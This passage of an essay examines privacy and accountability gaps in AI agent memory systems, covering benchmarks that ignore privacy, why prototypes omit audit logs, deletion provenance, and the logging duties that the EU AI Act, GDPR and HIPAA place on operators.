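Researchers compete on benchmarks, and benchmarks of agent memory mostly test whether the agent remembers. Ding and colleagues examined twelve of them closely and found that none scored whether an agent respected a privacy or consent boundary, or whether it recovered after storing something false. Goel and colleagues note that the makers of Mem0 and of Hindsight, another memory product, publish results on accuracy and speed or token use, but not on privacy or security.

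An audit log doesn't change a prototype's answers, so a prototype with a perfect log gets the same score as one with none. A policy on what the agent may recall can lower the score. In the *HEAMS* tests, such a policy made messages somewhat less helpful, so a researcher judged only on helpfulness would switch it off.

Scoring only the restrictions would create the opposite problem, as Ding and colleagues showed in a small pilot. They replayed nine invented sequences of events to several memory systems. In one, a user stores a billing address, the software restarts, a colleague proposes a different address, and the user asks for the first to be deleted. The researchers then checked 15 duties, such as recording the deletion, pointing out the conflict and refusing a task whose permission had lapsed, and ran 41 checks for leaks and similar violations.

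| System | Duties met (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program written to follow the rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that store all the text | 7 each | 40 each |
| Mem0, in one local configuration | 3 | 36 |

An agent without a memory never leaks. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Mem0 did worse than plain storage, probably because it reduced each event to short facts and dropped details about permissions and deletions. A larger language model didn't help, which is consistent with the information being missing from the store. Ding and colleagues don't present this as a verdict on Mem0. They wrote both the test and the program that passed it, and they did not test whether adding a few fields for permissions and deletions would have closed the gap.

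To avoid the problem of the empty memory, Lin and colleagues propose that a system should meet its restrictions and also reach a minimum score on permitted tasks, set above what the same agent scores with its memory switched off. Tests are starting to move in this direction. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) lists GateMem, which tests whether people see only what they are allowed to see and whether deleted information stays deleted, and MAP-Graph, which deals with permissions and their withdrawal.

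Goel and colleagues offer a standard card for features that can't be measured with a score, on which developers describe how a memory system stores and controls data. Nian and colleagues have a similar card with six questions, including which actions a system logs, what protects the log from changes and what happens if the log is missing. Even a card reporting that a system had none of these protections would at least have warned the clinic.

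It is hard to say how much benchmarks explain the lack of these protections. Nobody appears to have asked the developers why they left them out, and some would have seen no need for a log however their prototypes were scored.

### Why logs are missing although they are cheap

Computing time can't be the reason prototypes lack audit logs, because writing a log entry takes very little. Two research systems also show that recording everything is practical. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) has served as one scholar's working memory since May 2025. It logs each system call as it happens, and its searches are explicit database queries, so the user can run an old query again and see what it returned and why. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which assists scientists, keeps checkpoints, memory files and a version history. Separate audit agents can read these to trace a finding to its origin,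 and in one configuration they have read-only access.

In both cases users want to read the record, the scholar to learn where a remark came from and the scientist to check a result before relying on it. Most prototypes have no such reader. An audit log is useful when somebody who doesn't trust the operator needs to check what happened, but on a researcher's laptop the operator, the user and the only possible auditor are the same person. That person could also rewrite any log, even a hash-chained one, because detecting the change requires a witness outside the machine. I would guess that this lack of readers explains the missing logs better than cost does, but the evidence is only two examples.

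Another common worry is that audit logs are themselves sensitive, and a log that copies every question and passage does become a second private datastore. But a log of identifiers, times and keyed hashes would give a thief little of value beyond the transcripts and traces that developers already keep. Designing the log carefully is therefore a better response to this worry than having no log.

Recording the provenance of memories can make deletions disruptive. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a memory that treats everything the model could see while writing an entry as a source of that entry. When a user deletes a source, the software makes every entry derived from it unreadable. In tests on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns made 73.0% of the derived memories unreadable if the model had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% if it had summarised four turns at a time. Until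 the software rebuilt the lost entries, the score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole sessions, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn stretches. An author who added complete source links to an existing prototype might therefore have to change how it summarises, which takes more work than writing a line to a log file.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Legal duties fall mainly on whoever puts a system to use. The EU AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)). It also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). A doctoral student who publishes an agent with a paper has no logging duty under the Act, but a clinic that installs the same code for its doctors can't rely on either exclusion.

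Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Suppliers, and organisations that use the systems, must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). High-risk systems include those used to decide who is entitled to public health services or to triage emergency patients, and medical devices that need an outside assessment. The clinic's search tool probably falls outside these groups if it only finds Weber's note, but it may count as a medical device if it recommends a replacement for metformin.

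The Act originally set a starting date of August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, so an operator would need to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies.

The GDPR has no general exemption for research. A European laboratory that loads real people's emails into a datastore is processing personal data, and Article 89 requires safeguards such as using no more data than necessary. Article 2(2)(c) exempts what a person does in a purely personal or household activity, which would normally cover Weber's private use of her agent. Recital 18 says the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such use, so her memory provider has duties under it.

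The household exemption also has limits. In the Lindqvist case of 2003, under an earlier directive with the same exemption, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover a Swedish parish volunteer who had written on a public web page about her colleagues, including one's foot injury. Weber could likewise lose the exemption if an agent posted her remarks about her mother's health online. Where the GDPR applies, it requires security appropriate to the risk (Article 32) and the ability to demonstrate compliance (Article 5(2)). An access log is an obvious way to meet both requirements, but neither article mentions one.

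The clearest duty to log comes from the United States, where the security rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic health information (45 CFR 164.312(b)). The rule applies whether or not the system uses AI, so an American clinic would need a log for its RAG system from the first day. It binds health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle data for them. It does not bind patients, so it would cover Weber's diagnosis in the clinic's datastore but not on her laptop. It also exempts properly de-identified records, which are used in much academic work on medical text.

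None of the three laws requires differential privacy, so authors are mostly right that the law doesn't oblige them to add these protections to a paper's code. The duty falls on the operator, and the code may have nowhere to attach a log. Nian and colleagues point out that nobody can restore a field later if the software never recorded it.

### Which omissions hold up

Omitting differential privacy from a personal memory is reasonable, and would be even if adding it took no extra work or computation. Omitting an access log is also reasonable when the agent has one user and isn't connected to anything else, or when the people in the memory are fictional, as in Generative Agents.

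Other omissions are only for convenience. A store with several users needs an owner check, and the tests that Lin and colleagues describe show how little that takes. An agent that can both read strangers' text and send messages needs a record of what it sent and which sources it had read, even if it serves only Weber, because otherwise she can't find out what left her laptop. The burden of logging doesn't justify the omission in either case. Differential privacy for questions about groups of patients is an intermediate case. The loss of detail is a fair reason to leave it out of a prototype, but not to let strangers query the original records without it.

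Researchers could make these protections much easier to add later by sending every read and write of memory through a single function. An operator such as a clinic could then add its permission check and log in one place, and the prototype's benchmark scores would not suffer. The operator would still need to protect the stored files themselves.

| Setting | Access control | Provenance and audit log | Differential privacy |
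|---|---|---|---|
| One user, one computer, no outside connection | The computer's own login and an encrypted disk | Log optional; source links help the user to correct and delete | No, because it would block exact recall |
| One user, with web, email or other tools | Rules on which tools and recipients may get which memories | Every outgoing message and every memory write, with its sources, stored where the agent can't edit it | No, for the same reason |
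| Memory shared by a team | Permissions checked before the search, and again when a private entry becomes shared | Who read and wrote which entry, with links that carry deletions through to summaries | Only for statistics that leave the team |
| Public service over sensitive records | No public access to individual records; staff limited by role | Tamper-evident log with an outside witness, private text kept separately, fixed retention period | Yes, for questions about groups, with a budget that covers each person across all questions |
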